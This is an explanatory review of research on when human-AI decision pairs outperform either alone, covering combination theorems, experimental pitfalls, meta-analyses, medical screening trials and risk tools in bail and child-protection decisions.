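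The results mostly fit the theory. Mixed pairs did well when people and machines were about equally accurate, but a person paired with AlexNet, an older and weaker model, didn't always beat two people. The computer had learned the correlations from labelled photographs, which a person weighing a recommendation usually can't do.

Making a model's errors less like people's is also hard. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* tried prompts designed to make language models err in the opposite direction from people on forecasting questions, with limited success. It suggests that developers may have to intervene during training.

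### Why no fixed way of combining is safe

A lender without such records might average the officer's and the model's probabilities, or follow whichever is more confident. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that, on some populations, either rule is less accurate than both the officer and the model, even if both sets of probabilities are perfectly calibrated. The same is true of any fixed rule that turns the two probabilities into a yes or no, unless it essentially always follows the same one of the two.

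An invented example with 170 applicants shows how this happens.

| Applicants | Officer's probability | Model's probability | Average | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 40% | 80% | 60% | All default |
| 20 | 40% | 100% | 70% | All repay |
| 120 | 100% | 80% | 90% | All repay |

The officer and the model are both calibrated. Of the 50 applicants the officer rates at 40%, 20 repay, and of the 150 the model rates at 80%, 120 repay. The officer would refuse the applicants in the first two rows and be right on 150 applicants overall. The model would approve everyone and be right on 140. Averaging their predictions would lead to the same decisions as the model's.

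If we add another 170 applicants with the officer's and model's figures swapped, the officer and the model are each right on 290 of the 340, but the average of their figures is right on only 280. Following whichever is more confident also gets 280 right.

The general proof uses the same construction. If a rule doesn't always follow the officer, it must overrule the officer at some pair of probabilities. Peng and colleagues build a population in which the rule is wrong about every applicant with that pair, and add other applicants to keep both sets of probabilities calibrated. The rule is then less accurate than the officer and no more accurate than the model. They build a second population in which the rule is less accurate than the model and no more accurate than the officer, and merge the two.

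Calibration doesn't prevent this because it holds only on average. Of the 150 applicants to whom the model gives an 80% chance of repaying, 80% do repay, but none of those to whom the officer gives 40% do. A calibrated probability of 0% or 100% can't be wrong for any group of applicants, but even one of 95% can. A lender can therefore safely follow the officer and switch to the model only when the model is certain, or follow the model and switch to the officer only when the officer is certain.

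Peng and colleagues identify two other ways around the problem. If the two judgements are independent, combining them can help, just as a majority of independent jurors is more accurate than any one juror. But an officer and a model that read the same file are unlikely to be independent. The second, more practical way is to learn from records of past cases that include both judgements and the outcome. In the example, a lender with such records would see that nobody repays when one figure is 40% and the other is 80%. A lender that refused those applicants would be right on all 340. Learned deferral and the method of Steyvers and colleagues both use such records.

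The theorem describes the worst case, so it doesn't imply that averaging usually fails. It also applies only to the accuracy of yes-or-no decisions. If the lender instead measures the squared error of the probabilities, averaging them never gives a larger error than the worse of the two.

### Which groups gain

Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, study when complementarity is possible and how to avoid unfairness. According to Ferrario's summary, their framework sorts cases into types and assumes that the pair's error rate on each type lies between the person's and the model's. The pair therefore cannot beat the better of the two on any type, so complementarity is impossible if either the person or the model is at least as good as the other on every type. The pair can beat both overall only by relying more on the person for some types and more on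 the model for others.

This has consequences for fairness when the types are groups of people. In an invented example, two equally large groups have these error rates:

| | Group A | Group B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Officer alone** | 10% | 30% | 20% |
| **Model alone** | 20% | 10% | 15% |
| **Pair** | 12% | 14% | 13% |

The pair achieves complementarity, but group A was better off with the officer alone and group B with the model alone. If the lender previously used only officers, adding the model leaves neither group worse off only if the pair's error rate is no higher than the officer's, which is 10% for group A and 30% for group B.

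Real groups contain several types of case, so the officer and the model together can sometimes make fewer errors on a group than either does alone. For example, the officer may be better at judging the group's restaurants and the model better at judging its shops. A lender should therefore compare the error rates of the officer, the model and the pair within each group.

### Comparing people with an ideal user

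The oracle ceiling assumes that someone knows in advance which answer is right, but no officer can know this. Guo, Hullman and colleagues instead use a benchmark from decision theory, comparing people with an ideal user who makes the best possible use of the same information.

Suppose the lender also recorded how confident the officer was on the 270 applications where the officer and the model disagreed.

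| | Officer right | Model right |
|---|---|---|
| **Officer confident** | 85 | 25 |
| **Officer doubtful** | 35 | 125 |

An ideal user would follow the officer when the officer is confident and the model otherwise. This user would make 600 + 85 + 125 = 810 correct decisions. The model alone makes 750, so knowing the officer's confidence adds 60 correct decisions.

The actual pair made 790 correct decisions, 80 below the ceiling of 870. The benchmark divides this shortfall into 60 decisions that nobody could have got right with the available information and 20 that the officer got wrong by using that information poorly. The pair captured a third of the possible gain measured against the ceiling, or two-thirds measured against the ideal user.

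The lender can break down the 20 errors further. The officer overrode 100 recommendations. An ideal user limited to 100 overrides would have chosen them all from the 110 confident disagreements and made about 805 correct decisions. Most of the loss therefore came from overriding the wrong recommendations rather than from overriding too few. Training might recover some of it, but the officer or the model would need new information to reduce the other 60 errors.

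Like Fok and Weld's definition of reliance, this benchmark does not judge people with hindsight. But the lender needs enough past cases to estimate what the ideal user would know. If there are many confidence levels and few cases at each, chance patterns would make the benchmark too high.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar division in theory, in which the effect of AI advice depends on how much information it adds to what the person knows and how far the person misuses it. In the model, people treat the advice as independent of their own information even when both rest on the same evidence, like the officer who counts a missed payment twice.

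*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* derives a condition for complementarity, which is that an improving AI must become good enough to help the person before it becomes good enough to replace them. If the two share little information, even a weak AI helps, and the pair beats either alone until the AI is strong enough to work without the person. If they share more, a weak AI's advice does harm and an improving AI makes the person unnecessary sooner, so complementarity occurs over a narrower range of AI ability.

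### Mistakes in the design of experiments

A human-AI pair may seem to beat the model only because the test cases understate the model's usual accuracy. To get enough wrong advice to study, Schemmer and colleagues chose hotel reviews on which their model was right exactly half the time. People with its advice were right on 54% to 56% of them, about as often as people alone. But the model was right on 86% of reviews in general, so even a large gain over 50% would not have shown that people could improve on the model in normal use.

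As a rough estimate, people who see explanations would be right on about 67% of ordinary reviews, far below the model's 86%, if their reliance rates stayed the same and their errors were unrelated to the model's. Researchers can oversample a model's errors to learn how people respond to them, but they should then weight the results by how often such errors occur.

Participants may also have little reason to try, or little chance to learn where the model is weak. Schemmer and colleagues paid 12 cents per correct answer on top of a fixed fee, gave people two practice reviews, and didn't tell them how accurate the model was. Hemmer and colleagues let participants practise on two houses or three photographs, and paid the best tenth an extra pound. In the maze studies, a larger bonus reduced over-reliance, so weak incentives can change the result. An officer who has worked with a model for a year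 might be much better at judging when to override it, or might have stopped checking it.

Another mistake is to choose a threshold or routing rule on the same cases used to measure its accuracy. In the loan example, sending 200 random applications to the officer lowers the expected number of correct decisions from 750 to 744. If a designer tried 20 such random selections on the same 1,000 applications and reported the best, that selection would typically give about 756 correct decisions. The pair would appear to beat the model, but the selection would not improve decisions for new applicants.

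Designers can prevent this by choosing the rule on one set of cases and measuring it on another. Steyvers and colleagues divided their photographs into four parts, fitted the combination on three and tested it on the fourth, and repeated this until they had tested it on every part.

### Complementarity as evidence of reliability

Even a well-measured gain describes only past cases, while a patient or borrower wants to know whether to accept a decision now. Ferrario and colleagues argue that the gain is still useful as evidence that the decision process is reliable. They draw on computational reliabilism, which holds that people are justified in accepting a computed result if the process that produced it usually gives adequate results for that task. In their account, the process includes the person, the model and the way they work together.

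Complementarity is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliability in this sense. A process in which a person always follows a perfect model is reliable, even though the person cannot improve on the model. Two poor decision-makers can do better together than either does alone and still be unreliable. Ferrario and colleagues therefore also look for evidence that the task and data meet the field's standards, and that the institution trains its staff, monitors errors and checks the effects of updates.

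One of their examples is a forensic examiner who compares voice recordings with the help of software. The two usually agree, so working together improves accuracy only slightly, while each extra check takes scarce time and delays trials. The laboratory can still be highly reliable if it uses the software only on recordings of the kind it was validated for, has colleagues review the work, and regularly tests its examiners. By contrast, a student who catches a language model's mathematical mistakes may have a good record of complementarity, but little else supports the reliability of the answers.

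Ferrario and colleagues advise regulators not to require complementarity, because institutions would then aim for a better relative score instead of a more reliable process. They recommend reporting the losses of the person, the model and the pair, along with the size, cost and stability of any gain and the results for each group. The fact-checking calculations show why absolute accuracy should be reported too. When Agarwal and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol in these calculations, the best policy's estimated gain over the model alone fell from 2.4 points (the experiment had measured 1.6) to 0.3, while its estimated accuracy rose by 11 points. A regulator who compared only the gains would prefer the system with GPT-4o, even though it made almost twice as many errors.

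## What controlled experiments find on average

Many experiments on AI advice can't test for complementarity, because they only compare people who have a model's help with people who don't. For *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) searched three databases for experiments that also measured how the model performed alone. They found 5,126 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023 and kept 74, which reported 106 experiments. Many of these tested several kinds of advice or used several performance measures, giving 370 results in all.

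### The average loss

On average, human-AI pairs did worse than the better of the human or the AI alone, with an effect size of −0.23 (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). They did better than unaided people, with an effect size of 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74).

These figures are values of Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much scores vary between participants), with a correction for small samples. If the standard deviation of people's accuracy is 10 percentage points, a g of −0.23 means that the human-AI pair is 2.3 points less accurate than the better of the two alone. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

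Dividing each difference by the standard deviation lets researchers average results in different units, such as accuracy and dollars, but the result doesn't show how many errors the difference amounts to. On a task where the standard deviation is only 5 points, the same g is a loss of about 1 point.

The average also combines very different results.

| Experiments | Number of results | Pair compared with the better of the two alone (g) |
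|---|---|---|
| **Deciding** | 336 | −0.27 |
| Yes-or-no answers | 132 | −0.53 |
| Choosing a category | 180 | +0.11 |
| Estimating a number | 24 | −0.81 |
| **Creating text, images or other content** | 34 | +0.19 |
| **Model better alone** | 249 | −0.54 |
| **People better alone** | 121 | +0.46 |

The gain on creative tasks could be due to chance, but the difference between that gain and the loss on decision tasks is statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work combines parts that need human insight with routine parts that a model can do. In the decision experiments, by contrast, the person and the model usually each made the whole decision, and the person then chose the final answer.

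Loan approval is a yes-or-no decision, and decisions of that kind had poor results in the experiments. The lack of a middle answer is unlikely to be the main reason, because people who estimated numbers could compromise with the model and still did worse.

### When people are better than the model

Whether the human-AI pair gained or lost depended strongly on whether the human or the AI was better alone. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong, who used the same design and model accuracy for several tasks. The table shows two of these tasks.

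| | Fake hotel reviews | Bird photographs |
|---|---|---|
| **People alone** | 55% | 81% |
| **Model alone** | 73% | 73% |
| **People with the model** | 69% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the model. A rough calculation supports this, assuming that people's errors were unrelated to the model's and that the final answer was always either the person's original answer or the model's. Under these assumptions, when only one of the two was right, people chose it about 60% of the time for the reviews, which is worse than the 69% they would have achieved by always following the model. For the birds, they chose it about 86% of the time, compared with 61% if they had always kept their own answer.

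Explanations and displays of the model's confidence, which researchers have studied much more, made no significant difference to complementarity.

### How far the average can be trusted

The results vary so much that the average is a poor prediction for any particular lender or hospital. Vaccaro and colleagues estimate that chance differences between participants explain only about 2% of the variation. In 140 (44%) of the 315 decision results measured by accuracy, the human and AI together were more accurate than either alone.

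The average loss also depends partly on which tasks researchers chose. The model alone outperformed people alone in two-thirds of the results. If the results had been evenly split, the average would have been about −0.04 instead of −0.23, according to a rough calculation from the two figures in the table.

Almost half the results in the meta-analysis came from crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay. More than 95% of the systems used advice, so the meta-analysis provides little evidence about deferral.

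The experiments used models that are now old. The average effect was −0.56 for papers from 2020, −0.47 for 2021, 0.01 for 2022 and 0.11 for the first half of 2023. Vaccaro and colleagues think this may show progress, perhaps because researchers paid more attention to designing for complementarity. The mix of tasks may also have differed between years.

The loss can look larger than it is because the benchmark is whichever party, people or the model, had the higher average score in the experiment, and chance affects that score. Suppose both are truly right on 75% of cases, but a sample of people is equally likely to score 77% or 73%. The benchmark is then either the people's 77% or the model's 75%, which averages 76%, so a human-AI pair that is truly right on 75.5% of cases would appear to do worse than the benchmark on average. This bias is greatest when people and the model are about equally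 good, so it can't explain the large losses where the model was much better.

### What the reviewers objected to

Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information* contains the reviewers' objections and the replies. The first version of Vaccaro and colleagues' review covered only 25 papers and included new experiments on writing web pages with GPT-3. After the reviewers questioned its scope, the team dropped the experiments and expanded the review to 74 papers.

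One reviewer argued that either the person or the model is often better on average, so combining them is unlikely to improve average performance. The reviewer said people stay involved in bail decisions and radiology to prevent rare but serious errors, which an average doesn't capture. Vaccaro and colleagues replied that several experiments had found complementarity, and added a passage recommending measures that give more weight to more serious errors.

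The reply doesn't remove the problem, because the analysis still uses whatever measure each experiment reported. For example, a model might make 50 errors in 1,000 cases, two of which are each 100 times as harmful as the others. A human-AI pair that makes 55 ordinary errors would fail the usual test because it makes more errors, even though they do 55 units of harm and the model's do 248.

Another reviewer objected to calling a gain over unaided people "weak synergy". The reviewer wrote that if a strong model simply improves a weaker person's performance, the same is true of Google or a word processor. Vaccaro and colleagues renamed the gain "human augmentation".

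### Later evidence on feedback and generative AI

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-analysed the same 74 studies. They argue that most participants had little chance to learn when to trust the model. A typical study had one session of 30 cases with no practice, and only 10 of the studies gave feedback on whether an answer was right.

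The average effect was 0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without it, but the evidence for a difference was tentative. The evidence was stronger among experiments that gave explanations, where the averages were 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without. No study had randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, so other differences between the studies may explain the result. Loan officers would also benefit less from feedback than people who see the right answer after every case, because it takes a long time to find out whether borrowers repay.

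*AutoAnalysis*, by Vaccaro and colleagues, updates the earlier analysis for generative AI. It combines 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. Human-AI pairs again did better than unaided people (effect size 0.53). Only 171 of the results also had a measure of the AI alone, and in these the pair did worse than the better of the person and the AI working alone (−0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). This estimate is lower than the earlier one, but the intervals overlap, so it isn't good evidence that complementarity has become rarer.

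The 2024 paper suggested that generative AI might be especially promising for creating content. The new average, which covers both creating content and making decisions, provides no evidence that generative AI has solved the general problem. Pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, but this comparison wasn't randomised either. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the figures, and people checked only 30 papers at each stage.

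### A gain in managing stock

*AI Agents for Inventory Control* reports a clear gain. In a classroom experiment, 69 people played a game in which they repeatedly decided how much of a product to order. The game used real demand data, and they played with up to three products. Their score was their profit as a share of what they would have earned by meeting all demand without ever holding leftover stock.

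| Who decided | Average score |
|---|---|
| Standard ordering formula alone | 0.376 |
| Person, after seeing the formula's recommendation | 0.466 |
| Language model, after seeing the formula's recommendation | 0.482 |
| Person, after seeing both recommendations and the model's reasons | 0.534 |
| Language model, with a person's guidance every four rounds | 0.464 |

The paper calculates the gain for each product as the pair's average score minus the higher of the person's and the model's average scores. The average gain across products is 0.534 − 0.484 = 0.050, or about 10% of the better score. The "person alone" already had the formula's recommendation, so the experiment measures what a person and a language model add to each other when both can use the formula.

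People seem to have helped by noticing things the model missed. In one game, some orders never arrived, but the formula kept counting them as stock on the way. The model didn't always account for this, and people corrected for it by ordering more. Having people give occasional guidance worked less well than having them make each decision, perhaps because it gave them fewer chances to correct such mistakes.

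The overall gain is unlikely to be due to chance, but three products are a small sample of inventory problems. The paper's lower bound on the share of people who individually gained was between 30% and 60%, depending on the product. The individual gain averaged over everyone was clearly positive for only one product.

### Advice to doctors

In a trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 doctors diagnosed written cases with or without GPT-4. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* reports median scores of 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*. These scores allow a test of complementarity, and the doctors with GPT-4 scored 16 points below the model alone. That comparison was exploratory, and written cases leave out what a doctor would learn by examining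 the patient.

Two other trials show only augmentation, meaning a gain over unaided doctors. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* describes a trial in which GPT-4 raised 92 doctors' scores on treatment decisions by 6.5 points and added about two minutes per case. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, doctors included the right diagnosis among their top three in 75% of consultations with AI and 65% without.

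Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, tested a language model with real patients at 16 clinics in Kenya. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who have a three-year medical diploma, to work with or without the model. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the group with the model and 2.0% in the group without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the model, but the uncertainty interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

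The model did improve the officers' notes, diagnoses and treatment plans, as judged by experts who reviewed the records. The officers may have missed some of its benefit. Experts reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that came with the system's most serious alerts and rated 918 as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. The officers followed 195 of the 1,000 fully, 573 partly and 232 not at all, and the experts considered the officers' response justified in only 284 cases. The trial had no group in which the model decided alone, so it didn't measure complementarity.

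*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) applies the full test for complementarity to medical studies. One endoscopy setting passed, but two other endoscopy settings, a study of MRI scans and a study of heart traces did not. In the four that failed, the AI was better than the unaided doctors. The AI corrected some of the doctors' errors in every study, but the pair could still fail the test if the doctors didn't correct enough of the AI's errors.

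### Dividing the work in medicine

Only three of the 106 experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis gave people and the model separate parts of the task. In one, physical therapists gave feedback on a patient's features to a model, which then made the assessment. The model was right 93% of the time, compared with 87% without feedback and 75% for the therapists alone. In another, a model classified some images and passed the rest to people. Together they were 84% accurate, compared with 75% for the model alone and 67% for people alone. In the third, people edited a model's summaries, and the edited summaries were slightly worse than those people wrote themselves. The average effect size was 0.22, but with only four results the confidence interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87.

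CoDoC applies deferral to medical images, using a diagnostic model's confidence scores to decide whether to rely on the model or on the clinicians. Its developers measured complementarity by comparing CoDoC with both clinicians alone and the model alone on past breast cancer and tuberculosis screening cases, and they reported gains over both. But a test on past cases cannot measure whether deferral itself changes how clinicians decide.

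*CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* describes a similar system for judging liver scarring. Radiologists were better at recognising cirrhosis, and the model was better at recognising early scarring. The system reduced the number of scans radiologists had to assess by 74% to 92%. This reduction shows that the system saves time, but doesn't show whether it reduces errors.

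The Swedish MASAI trial tested a division of labour between radiologists and an AI model in breast screening. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the trial's AI group, the model gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10, as *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* explains. The model also marked suspicious areas, so the trial combined triage with advice.

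*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's final results. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening. The abstract, as reproduced by Cancer.fr, gives 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group, a ratio of 0.88 (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). According to Contemporary OB/GYN (2026), the researchers had decided in advance to accept a rate up to 20% higher with AI. The trial therefore shows that AI-supported screening did not raise the rate by more than that margin, but it doesn't establish that it prevented interval cancers.

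Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening found, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it. Specificity, the share of women without cancer who got a clear result, was 98.5% in both groups. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, while radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%.

Most of the rise in sensitivity came from these extra cancers. With as many interval cancers as the other group, the AI group would still have had a sensitivity of about 78%. Whether the women benefited therefore depends on how many of the extra cancers would have become harmful. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* describes a real benefit as likely because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes.

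MASAI didn't measure complementarity, because no group had its mammograms read by the model alone. It used two radiologists as the comparison, so it shows that a model can replace much of the second radiologist's work. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, a different model read 115,973 British mammograms by itself. It found 54.1% of cancers, compared with 43.7% for the first radiologist, but its specificity was slightly lower (94.3% against 95.2%). Any test of whether radiologists and AI do better together should therefore also compare them with the model alone.

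## How people override models in courts and child protection

If a judge detains a defendant before trial, nobody sees whether that person would have reoffended after release, so researchers can't tell whether the detention was a mistake. They call this the selective-labels problem, because the outcomes they can see depend on the decisions they want to evaluate. Lenders have the same problem with applicants they refuse. Researchers in a breast-screening trial can avoid it by following every woman to find out which cancers the radiologists missed.

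Looking only at the people judges release can mislead. Suppose two defendants have identical records, but one brings an employer who vouches for him and the other threatens a witness. The judge releases the first, who stays out of trouble, and detains the second. A researcher who sees only the records and the outcome of the release would conclude that people with this record are safe to release and count the detention as a mistake.

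### Comparing strict and lenient judges

Many courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, so a strict judge and a lenient one see similar defendants. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues used this to compare judges with an algorithm. In an invented example, two judges each decide 1,000 cases.

| | Released | Reoffended after release |
|---|---|---|
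| **Lenient judge** | 800 | 160 |
| **Strict judge** | 700 | 130 |
| **Lenient judge, then the algorithm detains the 100 with the highest scores** | 700 | 110 |

The strict judge detains 100 more people than the lenient one and prevents 30 of them from reoffending. The algorithm also detains 100 more, but prevents 50 from reoffending. Researchers can calculate the last row because the lenient judge released all 800 people, so their outcomes are known. The comparison keeps everyone the lenient judge detained in jail, so researchers don't have to guess what those people would have done if released, but it also doesn't test an algorithm working alone.

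Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues estimated that using an algorithm in New York City could reduce crime by up to 25% without jailing more people, or reduce the number of people jailed by up to 42% without increasing crime. These estimates require assumptions about the people whom judges detained. Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions?* reports a later estimate by Ashesh Rambachan that at least 20% of the city's judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct.

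### A randomised test in Wisconsin

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) uses a randomised experiment instead. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides at a first hearing whether to release an arrested person on a signature bond, which requires no payment, or to demand cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) uses the person's age and criminal history to score the risk that they will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A formula then turns the scores into a recommendation. The judge saw the scores and the recommendation in a random half of hearings.

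The experiment can show whether the score changed the number of mistakes the judge made, but not how many mistakes there were. In an invented example, each group has 1,000 hearings.

| | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| **Signature bond, no new crime** | 560 | 590 |
| **Signature bond, new crime** | 140 | 130 |
| **Cash bail** | 300 | 280 |

Let H be the number of people in each group who would commit no new crime on a signature bond. H is unknown, but random assignment makes it about the same in both groups. The judge demanded bail unnecessarily from H − 560 people in the group without the score and H − 590 in the group with it, a difference of 30 whatever the value of H. With the score, the judge also gave signature bonds to 10 fewer people who went on to commit a crime, so the score prevented 40 errors in total.

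This works only if the score affects an arrested person's behaviour solely through the judge's decision. Defence lawyers in Dane County could also see the score and might have told their clients about it, though it's hard to see why this would change behaviour much.

The interim results cover 1,891 first arrests. The judge's decision matched the recommendation in 69.9% of hearings without the score and 75.5% with it. But the score made no significant difference to the judge's error rate, and there was no sign that it led the judge to override the right recommendations. The experiment evaluated only one judge, as Grimon and Mills (2025) point out in *Better Together?*

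### Estimating how the score would do alone

The judge made every decision in the experiment, but researchers can still put limits on how well the PSA would have done alone. The judge decided 943 hearings without the score. According to the 2024 version of the paper by Ben-Michael and colleagues, the PSA's recommendation would have been harsher than the judge's decision in 195 of these and more lenient in 89. The researchers know who reoffended in the 195 because the judge gave a signature bond, but they don't know what would have happened on a signature bond in the 89 where the judge demanded bail.

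If a quarter of the 195 reoffended, about the rate in the whole study, following the recommendations would have corrected 49 of the judge's errors and added 146 new ones, a net increase of 97. The recommendations could have been right in anywhere from none to all of the other 89 hearings, so following them throughout would have led to between 8 and 186 more errors than the judge made.

Ben-Michael and colleagues found that following the PSA's recommendations alone would lead to unnecessary bail significantly more often than the judge's decisions did. Whether it would lead to more errors in total is less certain. The judge does better if an unnecessary demand for bail counts at least 1.78 times as much as a signature bond that leads to a new crime. No weighting they tried clearly favoured the PSA. Llama 3, an older open language model that was given only the PSA's inputs, was also harsher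 than the judge.

They also examined when the judge should see the score. The best simple policy was to show it only for people with high risk scores and a warning of violence, but this lowered the error rate by only about one percentage point.

### Better predictions may not change outcomes

*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) summarises the final results of the Dane County trial. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new crime, 45% got a signature bond when the score was available and 58% when it wasn't. But across all risk levels, 28% of people in the group with the score committed a new crime, compared with 27% in the other group. There were also no significant differences in missed court dates, days in jail or measures of racial fairness.

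Griffin and colleagues suggest two likely reasons. The first is that the PSA predicted poorly in Dane County, where people with high scores missed court only slightly more often than people with low ones. The second is that bail deterred hardly anyone. They estimate that only about 5% of arrested people would misbehave on a signature bond but not on bail. If this is right, even perfect predictions could not have improved the judge's decisions much.

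An accuracy test counts a demand for bail as correct if the person would have reoffended on a signature bond, even if the person also reoffends after paying bail. A court that wants to reduce crime also needs to know how much its decision changes what people do. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of risk assessment in criminal justice, concludes that AI aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

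### How well judges override

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied bail judges in an American city who could override an algorithm's recommendations. It estimated that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

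The better judges seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and to react less strongly to striking events. The evidence is only suggestive, but it is consistent with the results from the small-business lender in Zhejiang, where officers' notes from meetings were associated with better decisions. Since the average result doesn't describe every judge, a court could measure how well each judge overrides and train the weaker ones, or ask them for stronger reasons before they depart from a recommendation.

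The Dane County judge did better than the PSA on unnecessary bail, while most of the judges Angelova and colleagues studied did worse than the algorithm in that study. These findings are compatible because they come from different tools in different places, and the PSA's predictions in Dane County were weak. Whether a court should encourage overrides depends on both its judges and the quality of its algorithm.

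### When judges have other aims

An override that looks like a mistake may reflect a goal the algorithm wasn't designed to serve. Stevenson and Doleac (2024) studied risk scores in felony sentencing in Virginia. Judges gave longer sentences to people with higher scores and shorter ones to people with lower scores, but the study found no robust evidence that reoffending fell.

This was partly because judges were lenient towards young defendants, who are more likely to reoffend. Courts have long treated youth as a reason to blame someone less, so these judges may have been lenient despite understanding the risk. Counting every lenient sentence for a high-risk defendant as a prediction error would overstate how badly judges predict. The same caution applies to the New York City estimates.

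Other aims have less to do with justice. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their behaviour returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct before trial hardly changed. A judge may fear the publicity if a released defendant commits a serious crime, while few voters will hear about someone detained unnecessarily.

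A recommendation can also protect the judge who follows it. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a change in Kentucky to separate this effect from that of the information in the score. Judges there already saw risk scores before June 2011. They then also began to receive recommendations, but only for defendants whose scores were below a cut-off (Plausibly Exogenous, *Algorithmic Help*, 2023).

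For defendants near the cut-off, lenient recommendations raised the number of lenient bail decisions by 30% to 40%, which would take a judge who was lenient in half of such cases to between 65% and 70%. The scores contained no new information, so Albright suggests that recommendations made judges more lenient because they could partly blame the algorithm if a release went wrong. A designer who wants only to inform judges might therefore show a score without a recommendation.

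### Why people follow or reject a score

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's answer without looking hard enough for evidence against it, is one cause of over-reliance. It can lead a person to act on a wrong warning, or to miss a problem because no warning appeared. The bias may arise partly because people put in less effort, since those in the fact-checking experiment spent less time on statements when the model was confident.

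The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, leads to under-reliance. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts were less willing to use it, even when they had seen it outperform a person. They lost confidence in the algorithm faster than in a human forecaster after seeing both make the same mistake. For example, a loan officer who remembers one absurd recommendation might keep rejecting good ones.

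However, *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that members of the public gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. This preference weakened when the alternative was their own judgement. Professional forecasters relied on the algorithm less than the public did and were less accurate as a result.

Experience seems to matter in child protection as well. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) reports that less experienced hotline workers made decisions closer to the algorithm's scores than senior workers did, who had made such decisions before the tool existed. This alone doesn't show which group was right. But in an agency with high staff turnover, the workers who know how to decide without the score may soon leave.

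### Call screeners who saw wrong scores

When someone reports a child to Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a call screener decides whether the county should investigate. Since 2016, screeners have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), the tool estimates the chance that a judge will order the child removed from home within two years.

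The county later discovered that some of the tool's inputs had been miscalculated, so screeners had sometimes seen the wrong score. De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) compared these scores with the ones the tool should have shown. Screeners had changed their decisions after the county introduced the tool, so they weren't ignoring it. But they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even where an override needed a supervisor's approval.

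This is some of the best evidence that professionals can catch a model's errors in real work. The screeners had an advantage over people in many laboratory studies, because they could see the allegation and look up the family's records themselves. The errors were often mild, though, so the study is weaker evidence of how screeners would react to large ones. Screeners also followed wrong scores less often, which doesn't mean they caught every error.

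### An experiment with child-protection teams

Grimon and Mills ran a randomised trial of a similar tool in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022. Teams of about five social workers discussed each report and decided whether to investigate the family. The tool gave each child a score from 1 to 20 for the risk of removal to foster care within two years, based mostly on the family's history with the agency. It didn't use the new allegation, so the workers always had important information that the tool lacked.

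The researchers randomly assigned children, 4,681 in all, by household, to have their cases discussed by teams with or without the score. Workers could ignore the score, but according to their notes, they consulted it in at least 73% of cases where it was available. The researchers measured harm using hospital records because these don't depend on whether the agency investigated. Their index combines six kinds of hospital visit that often go with abuse or neglect, such as visits for injuries and drug exposure.

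| | Change with the score | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm index** | −0.05 standard deviations | 0.046 |
| **Hospital admissions with an injury** | −21% | 0.068 |
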